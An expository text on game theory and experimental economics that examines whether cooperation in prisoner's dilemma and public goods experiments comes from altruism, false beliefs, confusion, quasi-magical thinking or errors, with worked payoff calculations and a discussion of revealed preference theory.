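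Weinstein and Yildiz (2016) later narrowed the gap between the two models in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*. They proved that doubts about the payoffs of a single round can, after all, make Tit-for-Tat, or any other plan, a player's only reasonable choice. Such a player has intricate beliefs and is unsure even of his own payoffs, so he is rather hard to picture as a person in an experiment. They also proved that if all the payoffs the players consider possible are close enough to those of an ordinary dilemma, both players defect in every round, however long the game. So for cooperation to arise, she has to allow some chance that his preferences are quite different from a selfish player's, not just wonder whether he gets 1000 points or 990 for exploiting her.

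### False beliefs and true ones

Whether a selfish player who builds a reputation is making a mistake depends on who the other players are. Cooper and colleagues describe the reputation model as one in which everybody is selfish but holds "irrational beliefs" that some opponents are altruists. Chakraborty (2023) interprets it the same way in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. But the proof works equally well if the belief is correct. For example, if one player in ten plays Tit-for-Tat, a d of 0.1 is an accurate estimate.

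In the two-round game, suppose everyone believes that 35 percent of players are conditional cooperators, and that selfish players expect each other to cooperate in the first round. If there are in fact no conditional cooperators, everyone cooperates in the first round, defects in the second, and ends with 1,150 points. Each player has made a mistake, because she would have got 1,350 points, or 200 more, by defecting in both rounds while her partner cooperated in the first. But if both players had known the truth, they would have ended with 700 each, so both are better off than if neither had held the false belief.

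Now suppose that 35 percent really are conditional cooperators. Again everyone cooperates in the first round, but 35 percent also cooperate in the second. A selfish player earns 1,377.5 points on average, more than the 1,350 she would earn by defecting twice, so she has made no mistake. If the conditional cooperators act out of concern for others, their altruism is also an indirect cause of her cooperation.

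Counting everyone who cooperates in the first round as an altruist would give almost three times the true number of altruists. Most of that cooperation is strategic, but altruism still matters.

In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) analyse a two-round game whose players range from those who always prefer to defect, through conditional cooperators, to those who always prefer to cooperate. Players know how common each type is, so they have no false beliefs about people in general, but they don't know their partner's type. This gives them a reason to cooperate in the first round, because doing so improves the partner's opinion of them and makes the partner more likely to cooperate in the second.

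Cooperating early is a better investment when more is at stake later, so Andreoni and Samuelson's model predicts more first-round cooperation as the stakes shift towards the second round. The same is true in the two-round calculation. If all the second-round payoffs double, she still gives up 200 points by cooperating first, but the prize rises from 650 to 1,300, so the belief she needs falls from 31 percent to 15 percent.

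Real players who believe the other player may be altruistic seem to be partly right. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller refer to "homemade altruism", a natural tendency to cooperate that people bring to the experiment. Cooper and colleagues estimated that 12 to 13 percent of their players were altruists. If these were all conditional cooperators, a selfish player who knew the figure would have reason to try cooperating in a ten-round game, where the threshold is 8 percent, but not in a two-round game. Chakraborty's estimate is much higher, with 36 to 45 percent of players placing extra value on mutual cooperation and 40 to 49 percent being selfish.

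Players can know that some people are cooperative but misjudge how many. According to *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, people correctly identified the main kinds of strategy that others used but tended to underestimate how often others used the less cooperative ones. Suppose a quarter of players are conditional cooperators, but a player thinks 35 percent are. In the two-round game, a quarter is too few to justify cooperating first, so her cooperation depends on the overestimate, even though most of what she believes is true.

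### The choice of suspicion

The most serious objection to the reputation model is that it assumes just the kind of uncertainty that produces cooperation. A player might instead suspect the other of any number of other habits. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that in a long enough two-player game, the right choice of suspected habit can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the other could hold them to. The probability that a player has that habit can be as small as one likes.

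Tit-for-Tat has no more mathematical support than an arrangement in which she cooperates in every round and he cooperates only in every other round. On average, he gets 900 points per round and she gets 400. Suppose each player thinks there is a tiny chance that the other is committed to this arrangement, and so will keep to it as long as both have done so but defect forever once either breaks it. Both players get more than the 350 points per round they would earn from mutual defection, so if the game is long enough, two selfish players can keep to the arrangement until near the end.

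Fudenberg and Maskin partly answer this themselves by noting that one can argue for or against an equilibrium based on the type of irrationality it requires. Tit-for-Tat passes that test well. Kreps and colleagues call it simple and natural, and note that it won a tournament of strategies for the repeated dilemma organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. One-round experiments also show people cooperating when they expect cooperation, whereas it is hard to think of anyone who would insist on being exploited in every second round. Another reply is to derive the uncertainty instead of assuming it, as Guttman (2017) does in *Rational Actors, Tit-For-Tat Types, and the Evolution of Cooperation*, using an evolutionary model with both rational players and Tit-for-Tat types.

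These replies make it reasonable to suspect Tit-for-Tat, but they don't rule out other habits. Mailath and Samuelson's survey *Reputations in Repeated Games* (2013) describes unusual types as a small disturbance to a game in which everyone is normal, and recommends not restricting the set of possible types too much. By that standard, cooperation should still occur when she also suspects him of several other habits at once. Weinstein and Yildiz's result doesn't narrow the list, since it provides a rational foundation for every plan.

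The choice between suspicions must therefore be based on evidence about what players believe. Once that choice is made, the model is less flexible. If the suspected type is Tit-for-Tat, a selfish player may cooperate early in a long game, but never in the last round or in a one-round game.

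## Cooperation from mistaken beliefs about payoffs or about influence on others

A selfish player may still cooperate in a one-round game if she misunderstands the payoffs, thinks her choice can influence the other player, or expects him to choose as she does. She may also be following a habit from daily life, where she usually meets people again.

### Confusion about the payoffs

In the public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player gets back 0.4 tokens for each token she gives. If she mistakenly thinks she gets back the whole 1.6, she expects to gain 0.6 on every token, so she gives them all, however selfish she is and whatever the others do.

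Other misunderstandings make the best choice seem to depend on the other player. In the dilemma with payoffs of 800, 1000, 350 and 0, a player who swaps the 800 and the 1000 expects 1000p points from cooperating and 800p + 350(1 − p) from defecting, where p is the chance that he cooperates. She therefore cooperates if

550p > 350, or p > 0.64.

She cares only about her own points, but she behaves like a conditional cooperator.

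Players often misunderstand the payoffs. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, had 935 people in the United Kingdom play a one-round public goods game online. Each had 40 pence, and each penny contributed returned half a penny to every member of a group of four. Afterwards the experimenters asked which contribution would earn a player the most and which would earn the group the most, and paid 20 pence for each right answer. With short instructions taken from earlier studies, 43 percent of participants got both right. An on-screen calculator raised this to 51 percent. Longer instructions with formulas and worked examples, of the kind economists normally use, lowered it to 32 percent.

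Contributions did not differ significantly between people who got both answers right and those who didn't, under any of the three sets of instructions. If confusion were the main reason for giving, people who understood the game should have given less. The comparison is rough, because someone who knew that giving nothing would earn her the most could still fail the test by missing only the question about the group. Experimenters have measured confusion more directly by replacing the other players with computers, and by checking whether people give less as they learn the game.

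### Fear of detection

A player can understand every payoff and still be mistaken about how much her choice influences the other player's. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2018) consider someone who intends to cooperate but is tempted to defect. She fears that the other player will notice her change of mind, perhaps from a guilty look, and defect too. They call her translucent because she thinks others can partly see what she intends.

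Suppose she is sure that he will cooperate unless he detects her, which she thinks would happen with probability t. Cooperating brings her 800 points. Defecting brings 1000 if he doesn't notice and 350 if he does, or 1000 − 650t on average. She therefore cooperates if

650t > 200, or t > 0.31.

The threshold for a translucent player is the same as in the two-round game. She thinks the other player can punish her in the current round, whereas in the two-round game he could do so only in the next round.

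If she is less sure of him, she needs a greater fear of detection. Let p be the probability that he cooperates if she sticks to her plan. If she defects, the probability falls to (1 − t)p, so she cooperates if

800p > 350 + 650(1 − t)p.

Let p be the probability she assigns to his cooperating, and t the probability she assigns to his detecting her if she defects. For her to cooperate, t must be above 44 percent when p is 0.8, and above 85 percent when p is 0.5. If p is below 0.44, she defects even if he is certain to detect her, because he will probably defect anyway. A translucent player therefore needs trust to cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, although trust alone never gives a selfish player a reason to do so.

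Capraro and Halpern use a simpler dilemma, in which cooperating costs a player c and brings the other player b. A translucent player cooperates if tpb is at least c. An altruist with weight w cooperates if wb is at least c, so the two make the same choices whenever tp equals w. The same is true in the public goods game, so Struwe and colleagues' null result is as hard to explain by translucency as by simple altruism.

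Players in an anonymous computer experiment can't see each other's guilty looks, but Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring the fear of being detected with them from everyday life, where others often do notice. In an earlier version of the paper, Capraro and Halpern (2016) cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and evidence that pictures of watching eyes make people more generous, possibly because they feel more visible. However, the eyes could also remind people of a norm they accept, and neither finding shows that players in a dilemma expect a partner to detect them. Capraro and Halpern call for experiments to establish whether players hold this belief and how large t is.

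### Acting as if one choice could sway the other

A player can't influence a choice that she already knows. If the hope of influence makes people cooperate, they should cooperate less once they learn what the other player has done. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found this pattern. Students played a series of one-round dilemmas, supposedly with a different student each time. In some games they learned the other player's choice before making their own, and in others they didn't. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, repeated the comparison with 72 students, who each played 150 rounds against opponents who, unknown to them, did not exist. The cooperation rates were:

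| What the player knew | Shafir and Tversky | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% | 20% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% | 30% |
| Nothing | 37% | 36% |

Concern for the other player's payoff cannot easily explain the first set of results. If a player would defect against a defector and also against a cooperator, she should defect when she doesn't know which he is. Someone who cooperates without knowing should also cooperate in at least one of the other two cases. That could account for cooperation in at most 3 + 16 = 19 percent of choices, about half of the 37 percent rate that Shafir and Tversky observed. Reciprocity cannot easily explain the results either, since a reciprocal player should cooperate most when she knows the other player has cooperated.

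Shafir and Tversky suggested that people engage in quasi-magical thinking. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) explains that a quasi-magical thinker acts as if her choice could sway the other player's, without explicitly believing that it can. This makes her behavior hard to explain by false beliefs.

Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, turned the idea into a model. A player acts as if there were a probability m that the other player will do whatever she does. Otherwise he chooses independently and cooperates with probability p. With the same payoffs as before, she cooperates if

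450m > (350 − 150p)(1 − m).

She needs m above 0.31 if she is sure he would otherwise cooperate, and above 0.44 if she is sure he would otherwise defect. Unlike a translucent player, she may cooperate even if she expects anyone she can't influence to defect, because she hopes her cooperation will lead him to cooperate.

Daley and Sadowski point to an experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues as further support. People chose the selfish option more often when they alone decided what both players would get. An altruist has no reason to care whether the other player also has a move, but a magical thinker has nobody to influence when the other player makes no choice. A reciprocal player would also be more selfish in this case, since a passive partner does nothing to repay.

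The size of the effect varies a good deal. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found it again when players stated what they expected the other to do instead of being told. Xin and colleagues also found it, but cooperation was only 6 points higher when players didn't know the other's choice than when they knew the other had cooperated, compared with 21 points in the original. Of seven experiments listed in *Brainwave Phase Stability*, four show more cooperation when players didn't know the other's choice than when they knew it, whichever choice it was, by 3 to 14 points. Daley and Sadowski cite a study by Clark and Sefton as evidence that repeated play of such games can reverse the pattern, perhaps because reciprocity comes to matter more.

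Even if people do cooperate more when they don't know the other player's choice, they may not be thinking about influencing it. One rival explanation is that they cooperate by mistake, because they don't work through both possibilities and notice that defecting gives them a higher payoff in each. Xin and colleagues used players' choices and decision times to separate their initial leaning from the preference that built up as they deliberated. When players didn't know the other's choice, deliberation pushed them less strongly towards defecting. That is consistent with a failure to think the game through, but also with a hope of influencing the other player, which would weaken the case for defecting.

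Other researchers have fitted these results with models that use the mathematics of quantum theory, arguing that ordinary probability can't account for them. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, show that it can, provided that people who are unsure what the other player will do can behave differently both from people who are sure he will cooperate and from people who are sure he will defect. But their model can reproduce any three cooperation rates strictly between 0 and 100 percent, so its fit to Shafir and Tversky's three rates isn't evidence of why unsure people cooperate more.

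### Expecting the other player to choose alike

A player may expect the other to match her choice without believing that she influences him, simply because she thinks they are alike. Let s be the probability that they choose the same, whichever option she picks. Cooperating then brings her 800s points on average, and defecting brings 350s + 1000(1 − s), so she cooperates if

1450s > 1000, or s > 0.69.

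The psychologist Ilan Fischer's theory of cooperation, called subjective expected relative similarity, builds on this calculation. Each game has a similarity threshold, and a player cooperates if she thinks the chance of a match is above it. The threshold is a fraction. Its numerator is the difference between the payoffs for exploiting the other player and for being exploited, which is 1000 points here. Its denominator is the numerator plus the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is 450 points here. In any prisoner's dilemma the threshold is between 50 and 100 percent.

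A player who knows nothing about her partner can still have reason to expect the partner to choose as she does. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Krueger, Ullrich and Chen, 2016) calls this expectation social projection and argues that it requires no magical belief. Most people, by definition, make the more common choice, so a player's own choice is evidence of what others will do. Suppose she thinks the share of people who cooperate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If she treats her own choice as a sample of one, Bayes' rule gives a probability of two thirds that a stranger will choose the same, just short of the 69 percent she needs.

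The argument holds only if she does not know the cooperation rate. If she knows that 60 percent of players cooperate and the experimenter pairs people at random, her partner cooperates with probability 0.6 whatever she does, and her own choice gives her no further information. A player who still expects her partner to match her choice is making a mistake about probabilities.

People seem to project their own choices onto others even when doing so doesn't help them. In the volunteer's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues studied, one volunteer is enough, so two players do best by choosing differently. Across studies with over 1,000 participants, people's expectations of the other player were still positively correlated with their own choices.

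*The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* (Fischer and Savranevski, 2023) reports a test of the similarity theory. Pairs of students sat side by side and guessed whether sequences of symbols came from coin tosses or a basketball player's shots. They saw each other's answers to half of the twelve sequences, then played one game in separate cubicles. For the 140 students who played a prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator paid 20, mutual cooperation 16, and being exploited 1. Mutual defection paid 4 in one version and 12 in the other. The higher payoff raised the similarity threshold from 61 to 83 percent. The cooperation rate was 74 percent in the first version and 44 percent in the second.

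Altruism also predicts this fall in cooperation. In the first version, a player who cooperates with a defector gives up 3 and the defector gains 16, but in the second she gives up 11 and the defector gains 8. Charness and colleagues' results are ambiguous in the same way, because raising the reward for mutual cooperation both lowered the similarity threshold from 86 to 60 percent and reduced what a player gave up by cooperating.

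The students' ratings of each other are more relevant. After choosing but before learning the result, each student rated how similar the other's thinking was to their own. Of those who rated the similarity in the upper half of the scale, 65 percent had cooperated, compared with 47 percent of the rest. Since the ratings came after the choice, a player who had cooperated may have rated her partner as similar to justify it. She may also have treated him well because she liked him. *Similarity predicts cross-national social preferences* takes this second view, in which perceived similarity is a cue for how much to care about someone. On this view, similarity raises w, the weight on his payoff, and her expectations need not change.

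### Is it a mistake to act on similarity?

Suppose a player has good grounds for thinking there is a 90 percent probability that the other player will choose as she does. Evidential decision theorists judge an option by what a person should expect to earn, given that she chooses it. Daley and Sadowski summarise these theorists' argument that a similar player will probably deliberate in the same way and reach a similar conclusion. On this view, she should expect 720 points if she cooperates and 415 if she defects, so cooperating is the rational choice.

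Causal decision theorists answer that only the effects of her choice should count. Her cooperation is good evidence that he is cooperating, but he chooses separately, so nothing she does can change his choice. Defection is therefore still her dominant strategy.

An evidential theorist can point out that cooperators who meet people like themselves usually get 800 points, while defectors who do usually get 350. The causal theorist can reply that the cooperators were lucky in their partners, and that each would have got 1000 by defecting.

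Both sides accept that she holds a false belief if she has overestimated the similarity. If her estimate is sound, both must accept that her belief is true, and the causal theorist objects instead that she draws the wrong conclusion from it. A mistaken belief therefore explains her cooperation only if she has overestimated the similarity.

In experiments, the order of moves can help to distinguish reasoning from similarity from a belief in influence. Daley and Sadowski report that Morris and colleagues (1998) found more cooperation among people who moved first than among people who moved second, even though the second player didn't learn the first player's choice. The order matters to someone who at least half believes that she can affect the other player's choice only before it is made, but it shouldn't matter to someone who relies on similarity, because she has the same evidence in both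 positions.

### Habits from repeated life

Outside the laboratory, people who cooperate often gain from it later. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, people who regularly benefit this way come to cooperate automatically, and their first impulse is to cooperate even in a one-shot game with a stranger. If they stop to think, they notice that cooperating lowers their payoff in this game. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people will cooperate more when they have to decide quickly.

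David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak tested this by asking some participants to decide within ten seconds and others to think for at least ten. In one of the original experiments, 48 percent of the first group missed the deadline, as did 66 percent in a replication by 21 laboratories. In both, the group told to hurry gave more only if the analysis left out those who had missed the deadline. Slow deciders tend to be less cooperative, so leaving them out raises the group's average and can create a false effect. But because they weren't hurried, including them can hide a real effect.

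Isler and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid this problem. They let participants practise with the response slider first and withheld the earnings of anyone who broke the time limit, and at least 90 percent of each group complied. With the short instructions, hurried participants gave 7.4 percentage points more of their endowment (95 percent confidence interval −0.2 to 15.1), a difference that was significant in a rank test. With the calculator, they gave 4.8 points more, which was not significant, and with the long instructions, they gave 0.5 points less. Isler and colleagues had expected the long instructions to produce no effect because they thought analytical instructions make everyone reflect.

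Confusion doesn't seem to cause the effect. With the short instructions, the effect was significant only among people who had answered both questions about the game correctly, although the estimates for the two groups overlap widely. The hypothesis predicts such a difference, because reflection can discourage cooperation only in people who see that defecting pays more. *Spontaneous Giving under Structural Inequality* provides separate support, since prompting people to rely on intuition increased cooperation in an experiment without time pressure.

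However, an effect of about 7 points leaves most cooperation unexplained. People who had to wait still gave more than half their endowment. They may have had other reasons to give, or, as Isler and colleagues acknowledge, their habits may be too strong for a few seconds of thought to overcome.

### Why selection might favour cooperating once

Andrew Delton and colleagues proposed an evolutionary explanation of generosity in one-shot encounters, based on the difficulty of knowing whether one will meet a stranger again. The payoffs of 800, 1000, 350 and 0 can illustrate the logic. Suppose the other player plays Tit-for-Tat. If they meet only once, cooperating costs her 200 points. If they meet for ten rounds, she gets 8,200 by cooperating until the last round and 4,150 by defecting throughout, so treating the encounter as a one-off costs her 4,050. When q is the probability that they will meet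 again for the full ten rounds, she should cooperate if

4050q > 200(1 − q), or q > 0.047.

She should cooperate even if she is 95 percent sure she will never see him again. Natural selection could favour people who cooperate with strangers despite fairly strong signs that they won't meet again.

This calculation assumes that the other player rewards cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin's result on repeated games implies that many other patterns of behaviour can also sustain themselves. If others defect from the start and keep defecting whatever she does, cooperating loses her 350 points in every round, so her total loss grows as the relationship continues. Selection should then favour learning what others do over cooperating automatically. The argument therefore works best in groups that already cooperate, and something else has to explain how their cooperation began.

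Selection might also act on how people see the payoffs. In the evolutionary model in *Evolving useful delusions*, selfish agents do what is best according to the payoffs they perceive, and evolve misperceptions that lead them to cooperate. A bias towards quasi-magical thinking also promotes cooperation in the model, but less strongly.

A person who cooperates today need not be mistaken. Selection could have left her with a lingering doubt about whether an encounter is really a one-off, which would be a false belief in an anonymous experiment. But it could also have given her a warm glow from cooperating, because people who enjoyed cooperating did better on average when they met repeatedly. She may then cooperate because she wants to, even if she knows she will never meet her partner again.

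## Why one cooperation rate fits several explanations

An experimenter who only counts cooperative choices can't tell altruism, false beliefs and decision errors apart, because they can all produce the same cooperation rate. Economists call this an identification problem, and no number of additional choices would solve it.

### One equation, three unknowns

Cooper and colleagues faced this problem in an experiment where players could not build reputations. They divided 40 students into a red group and a blue group, and each red player met each blue player once, for a single round of the dilemma with payoffs of 800, 1000, 350 and 0. They ordered the meetings so that a player's choice could not affect anyone she would meet later, even through a chain of other people. In the last ten of the 20 games, players cooperated 22 percent of the time.

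Suppose that there are only altruists, who intend to cooperate, and selfish players, who intend to defect, and that both sometimes err. Let a be the share of altruists, c the chance that an altruist cooperates, and e the chance that a selfish player cooperates by mistake. Then

0.22 = a × c + (1 − a) × e.

This is one equation with three unknowns, and it has infinitely many solutions. Here are four:

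| Share of altruists (a) | Chance that an altruist cooperates (c) | Chance that a selfish player errs (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 22% |
| 10% | 85% | 15% |
| 22% | 100% | 0% |
| 44% | 50% | 0% |

Even if we assume players do what they intend at least half the time, the share of altruists could be anything from 0 to 44 percent. With 40 million players instead of 40, the experimenters would know the cooperation rate to several decimal places, but the range would be just as wide.

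The equation also doesn't distinguish selfish players who misread the payoffs from those who press the wrong key, because e counts both.

### What repeated choices add

Each player made ten choices in those last ten games, and the explanations differ in how they spread the cooperation across people. If 22 percent of players were altruists who never erred, about nine of the 40 would cooperate every time and the rest never. If everyone were selfish and erred 22 percent of the time, nearly everyone would cooperate occasionally. The players' actual records match neither pattern:

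| Times a player cooperated, out of ten | Players expected if 22% are unerring altruists | Players expected if all are selfish and err 22% of the time | Actual players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 3.3 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 34.7 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 6 to 9 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.0 | 1 |

Five players cooperated more than half the time. If all players were selfish and made errors at the same rate, that many would cooperate this often in fewer than one experiment in 10,000.

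Cooper and colleagues therefore classified players one by one. They called a player an altruist if she cooperated in more than half of her games and selfish if she cooperated in fewer than half. By this rule 12.5 percent were altruists, who erred 28 percent of the time on average, and 85 percent were selfish players, who erred 14 percent of the time. The remaining player cooperated exactly five times. Together they give the right total:

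0.125 × 0.72 + 0.85 × 0.14 + 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.22.

Only one player in eight was an altruist by this count, but the altruists made 36 of the 89 cooperative choices, or 40 percent. The selfish players made 48, more than half.

The rule relies on the assumption that nobody errs more than half the time. Without it, a player who cooperated in eight games out of ten could be a selfish player with an error rate of 80 percent. A model with no altruists would match the 40 records perfectly if each selfish player could have any error rate. The assumption is reasonable, because it is hard to believe that someone would do the opposite of what she wants four times out of five, but the players' choices alone don't establish it.

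Cooper and colleagues checked their estimates against how often pairs of players reached each outcome. The estimates imply that both players defect in 60.6 percent of games and both cooperate in 4.9 percent, close to the actual figures of 62.0 and 6.5 percent. This match is not evidence for their particular mix of types, because players met regardless of type, and so the predicted chance that both defect is the square of the overall defection rate. A population of selfish players who all err 22 percent of the time would give almost the same predictions, 60.8 and 4.8 percent.

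### Errors that may be changes of belief

A choice that looks like an error may be a sensible response to a belief that the experimenter can't see. For example, a player with a warm glow worth 300 points wants to cooperate only if she thinks the other player has more than a one in three chance of cooperating. Suppose her estimate is above a third in six games and below it in four. She cooperates in just those six games and so makes the right choice for herself every time, but the rule classifies her as an altruist who errs 40 percent of the time. Three of the five altruists had this record. Cooper and colleagues suggest this problem as a reason why altruists seemed to err more than selfish players.

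The rule could also misclassify players on the other side of the cutoff. If her estimate is above a third in only three games, the rule classifies her as a selfish player who errs 30 percent of the time. Nine players had that record, and some of them may have been conditional cooperators with little faith in others. If so, more than 12.5 percent of the players got something out of cooperating besides points.

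Errors and changes of belief can both affect a player's choices, so an experimenter has to record beliefs as well as choices to tell them apart. *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2019) reports an experiment that did this for a family of other two-player games. In its model, players' beliefs vary randomly, and so do the choices they make given those beliefs.

### When both causes are necessary

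A false belief can combine with altruism in the same choice, just as it can with a warm glow. Take a player who puts a weight w on the other player's points and thinks he will cooperate with probability p. On average, cooperating costs her 350 − 150p points and brings him 650 + 150p, so she cooperates if

w > (350 − 150p)/(650 + 150p).

The weight she needs to cooperate falls from 0.54 to 0.25 as p, the chance she thinks he will cooperate, rises from 0 to 1. It is 0.46 when p is 22 percent and 0.38 when p is 50 percent. A single act of cooperation shows only that her weight is above the cutoff for her belief, so she may be quite altruistic and pessimistic, or less altruistic and more trusting.

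A player with a weight of 0.4 cooperates only if she thinks he has at least a 43 percent chance of cooperating. Suppose she expects 50 percent and the truth is 22 percent. Her choice depends on both her weight and her belief:

| | She expects 50% cooperation | She expects 22% cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.4 | Cooperates | Defects |
| Weight of 0 | Defects | Defects |

If a player cooperates only because she is both altruistic and mistaken, correcting her belief or removing her altruism would end her cooperation. By that test, each cause accounts for 100 percent of it, and the shares add up to 200 percent. Adding either cause alone to a selfish, well-informed player would not make her cooperate, so by this second test each accounts for 0 percent. One could split the credit equally, but that would only be a convention.

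The same problem affects whole groups. If 22 percent of players cooperate, for example, 10 percent could be unconditional altruists, 8 percent could be like the player above, and 4 percent could be selfish players who err. Removing altruism would then lower cooperation by 18 points, correcting beliefs would lower it by 8, and eliminating errors would lower it by 4. These add up to 30 points rather than 22 because the players in the 8 percent group are counted twice. A claim that altruism is responsible for some percentage of cooperation therefore means little unless it specifies what would happen to people's beliefs if the altruism were gone.

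The cutoff for any other prisoner's dilemma follows in the same way. Let T be the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited. She cooperates if

w > [p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)] / [p(R − S) + (1 − p)(T − P)].

The cutoff is her average cost divided by his average gain. Here, cooperating with a defector costs her more than cooperating with a cooperator (350 against 200), so the cutoff falls as she becomes more trusting. If it cost her less, the cutoff would rise with her trust, making her more inclined to defect.

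### Beliefs about other people's altruism

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the same cutoff and asks where a player's expectation of cooperation comes from. In the model, each player knows her own weight but not the other player's. Her belief about how altruistic other people are may be false, and it may differ from what the other player believes about her. To judge how likely he is to cooperate, she estimates the chance that his weight is above his cutoff. But his cutoff depends on what he expects of her, so neither can choose without a view of what the other expects.

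This means that people who care only a little about each other may all cooperate. Suppose everyone has a weight of 0.3, and therefore cooperates only if they expect at least about 80 percent of the others to cooperate. Suppose everyone also believes that 90 percent of the others have weights above 0.54 and so will cooperate whatever happens. Then everyone cooperates. They greatly overestimate each other's altruism, but they correctly predict that most people will cooperate, so they would never discover their mistake by watching each other play. An outside observer who saw everyone cooperating might also wrongly conclude that the group was highly altruistic.

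The same people, playing for the same payoffs and with true beliefs about how altruistic others are, may also cooperate a lot or very little, depending on how much cooperation they expect. Suppose 10 percent of a population are unconditional altruists, 60 percent have a weight of 0.4 and 30 percent are selfish, and everybody knows these figures. If they expect 70 percent to cooperate, the middle group joins the altruists, and 70 percent do cooperate. If they expect 10 percent, the middle group defects, and only 10 percent cooperate. Both expectations are correct, so nobody has a mistaken belief in either case. An experimenter comparing two such groups might well look for a difference in altruism or understanding when there is none.

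Hashidate shows that this can happen only when cooperating with a defector lowers a player's payoff more than cooperating with a cooperator does. Otherwise each player becomes less willing to cooperate as she expects more cooperation, and only one rate is consistent with everyone expecting it. In his example, T is 2, R is 1, P is 0 and S is −2, and the weights are spread evenly between one third and 1. Everyone cooperates if everyone expects it, and nobody does if nobody expects it. But a small rise in expected cooperation is enough to end the second outcome. If players expect even 1 percent to cooperate, about 1.5 percent will want to, and if expectations then follow behaviour, cooperation rises to 100 percent. In the population with rates of 10 and 70 percent, a small change in expectations makes no difference to either rate.

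It is an open question whether real groups settle on different rates in this way. Hashidate proposes running many separate groups with identical payoffs to see whether their cooperation rates cluster around a high value and a low one instead of a single value in between. The payoffs that Cooper and colleagues used would suit this test, but those that Charness and colleagues used would not, because cooperating never reduced a player's payoff more against a defector than against a cooperator.

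Hashidate also argues that a player who distrusts her own estimate will lean towards pessimism, and may defect even though her best guess favours cooperation. This works with payoffs of 800, 1000, 350 and 0. A player with a weight of 0.4 who expects 50 percent cooperation, but lowers this to 40 percent to be safe, will defect. So players can also differ in confidence, which a cooperation rate doesn't show. But the argument fails for games in which trust raises the cutoff, since pessimism then makes a player more willing to cooperate. Hashidate's main numerical example, with payoffs of 10, 5, 1 and 0, is such a game.

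The problem seems to come from a proposition about players who know each other's weights. For the payoffs of 800, 1000, 350 and 0, it implies that two selfish players will both cooperate, even though defection is their dominant strategy. The cutoff doesn't depend on this proposition.

### Can choices reveal what people want?

An older philosophical problem underlies the statistical one. According to revealed preference theory, a preference is only a pattern in a person's choices, so someone prefers x to y if she chooses x when y is available. If that were right, a player's cooperation would determine what she prefers, regardless of her beliefs.

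The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued for decades against defining preferences by choices, starting with *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000). In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (2023), he gives the example of Romeo, who would rather elope with Juliet than die but takes poison because he falsely believes she is dead. Eloping was still possible, so the definition implies that he preferred death to eloping. Hausman concludes that inferring preferences from choices requires assumptions about beliefs, and inferring beliefs from choices requires assumptions about preferences.

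The game theorist Ken Binmore defends the revealed preference view and applies it to the prisoner's dilemma, in an argument quoted by Lehtinen (2011) in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. To fill in a player's payoffs, Binmore first asks what she would do if she knew the other player would cooperate. If she would defect, he writes a higher number for defecting against a cooperator than for mutual cooperation. He then asks what she would do if she knew the other player would defect, and fills in the other two numbers in the same way. If she would defect in both cases and is consistent, she will also defect when she doesn't know what the other player will do. On this view, someone who cooperates was therefore never in a prisoner's dilemma, regardless of the payoffs in the experimenter's table.

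Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss*, calls the analysis of the dilemma "trivial", and it is trivial once the payoffs represent everything a player cares about. With those payoffs, the game isn't a dilemma for an altruist with a weight of 0.6. But experimenters are trying to find out what the players care about, so they don't know those payoffs in advance.

Binmore's procedure can't distinguish altruism from confusion, because a confused player can give the same answers as an altruist. A selfish player who misreads the table, swapping the 800 and the 1000, would cooperate if she knew the other player was going to. Binmore's rule therefore assigns her a higher number for mutual cooperation than for exploiting him, as it would for an altruist. But she wants only points, and would defect as soon as someone corrected her reading. Like Romeo, she has chosen something she doesn't want because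 of a false belief about her options.

Binmore's two questions are also reliable only if players are consistent. Some of Shafir and Tversky's players cooperated only when they didn't know the other player's choice, so their answers to the questions would wrongly predict that they defect.

Lehtinen agrees with Binmore that players in a true prisoner's dilemma should defect, but thinks the reason is dominance, not the definition of preference. He objects that nobody in the dilemma knows what the other player has chosen, so asking what a player would do if she knew is asking about a different game. Binmore himself insists that theorists must not change a game while they analyse it. Hausman makes a related objection in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* (2015). The dilemma assumes that each player prefers the other to cooperate, but she doesn't choose what the other does, so no choice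 of hers in the game could define that preference.

Some philosophers have recently defended revealed preference theory against the argument from belief. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses Johanna Thoma's version, in which economists describe a person's options as she sees them. Someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado has then chosen avocado, and her choice no longer suggests a taste for wasabi. Likewise, the player who misread the table has chosen "the option that pays 1000 against a cooperator", which is what a selfish player would choose. This gives the right answer, but, as Hausman replies, nobody can then observe what she chose without first knowing what she believed, so the experimenter still has to find out whether she misread the table.

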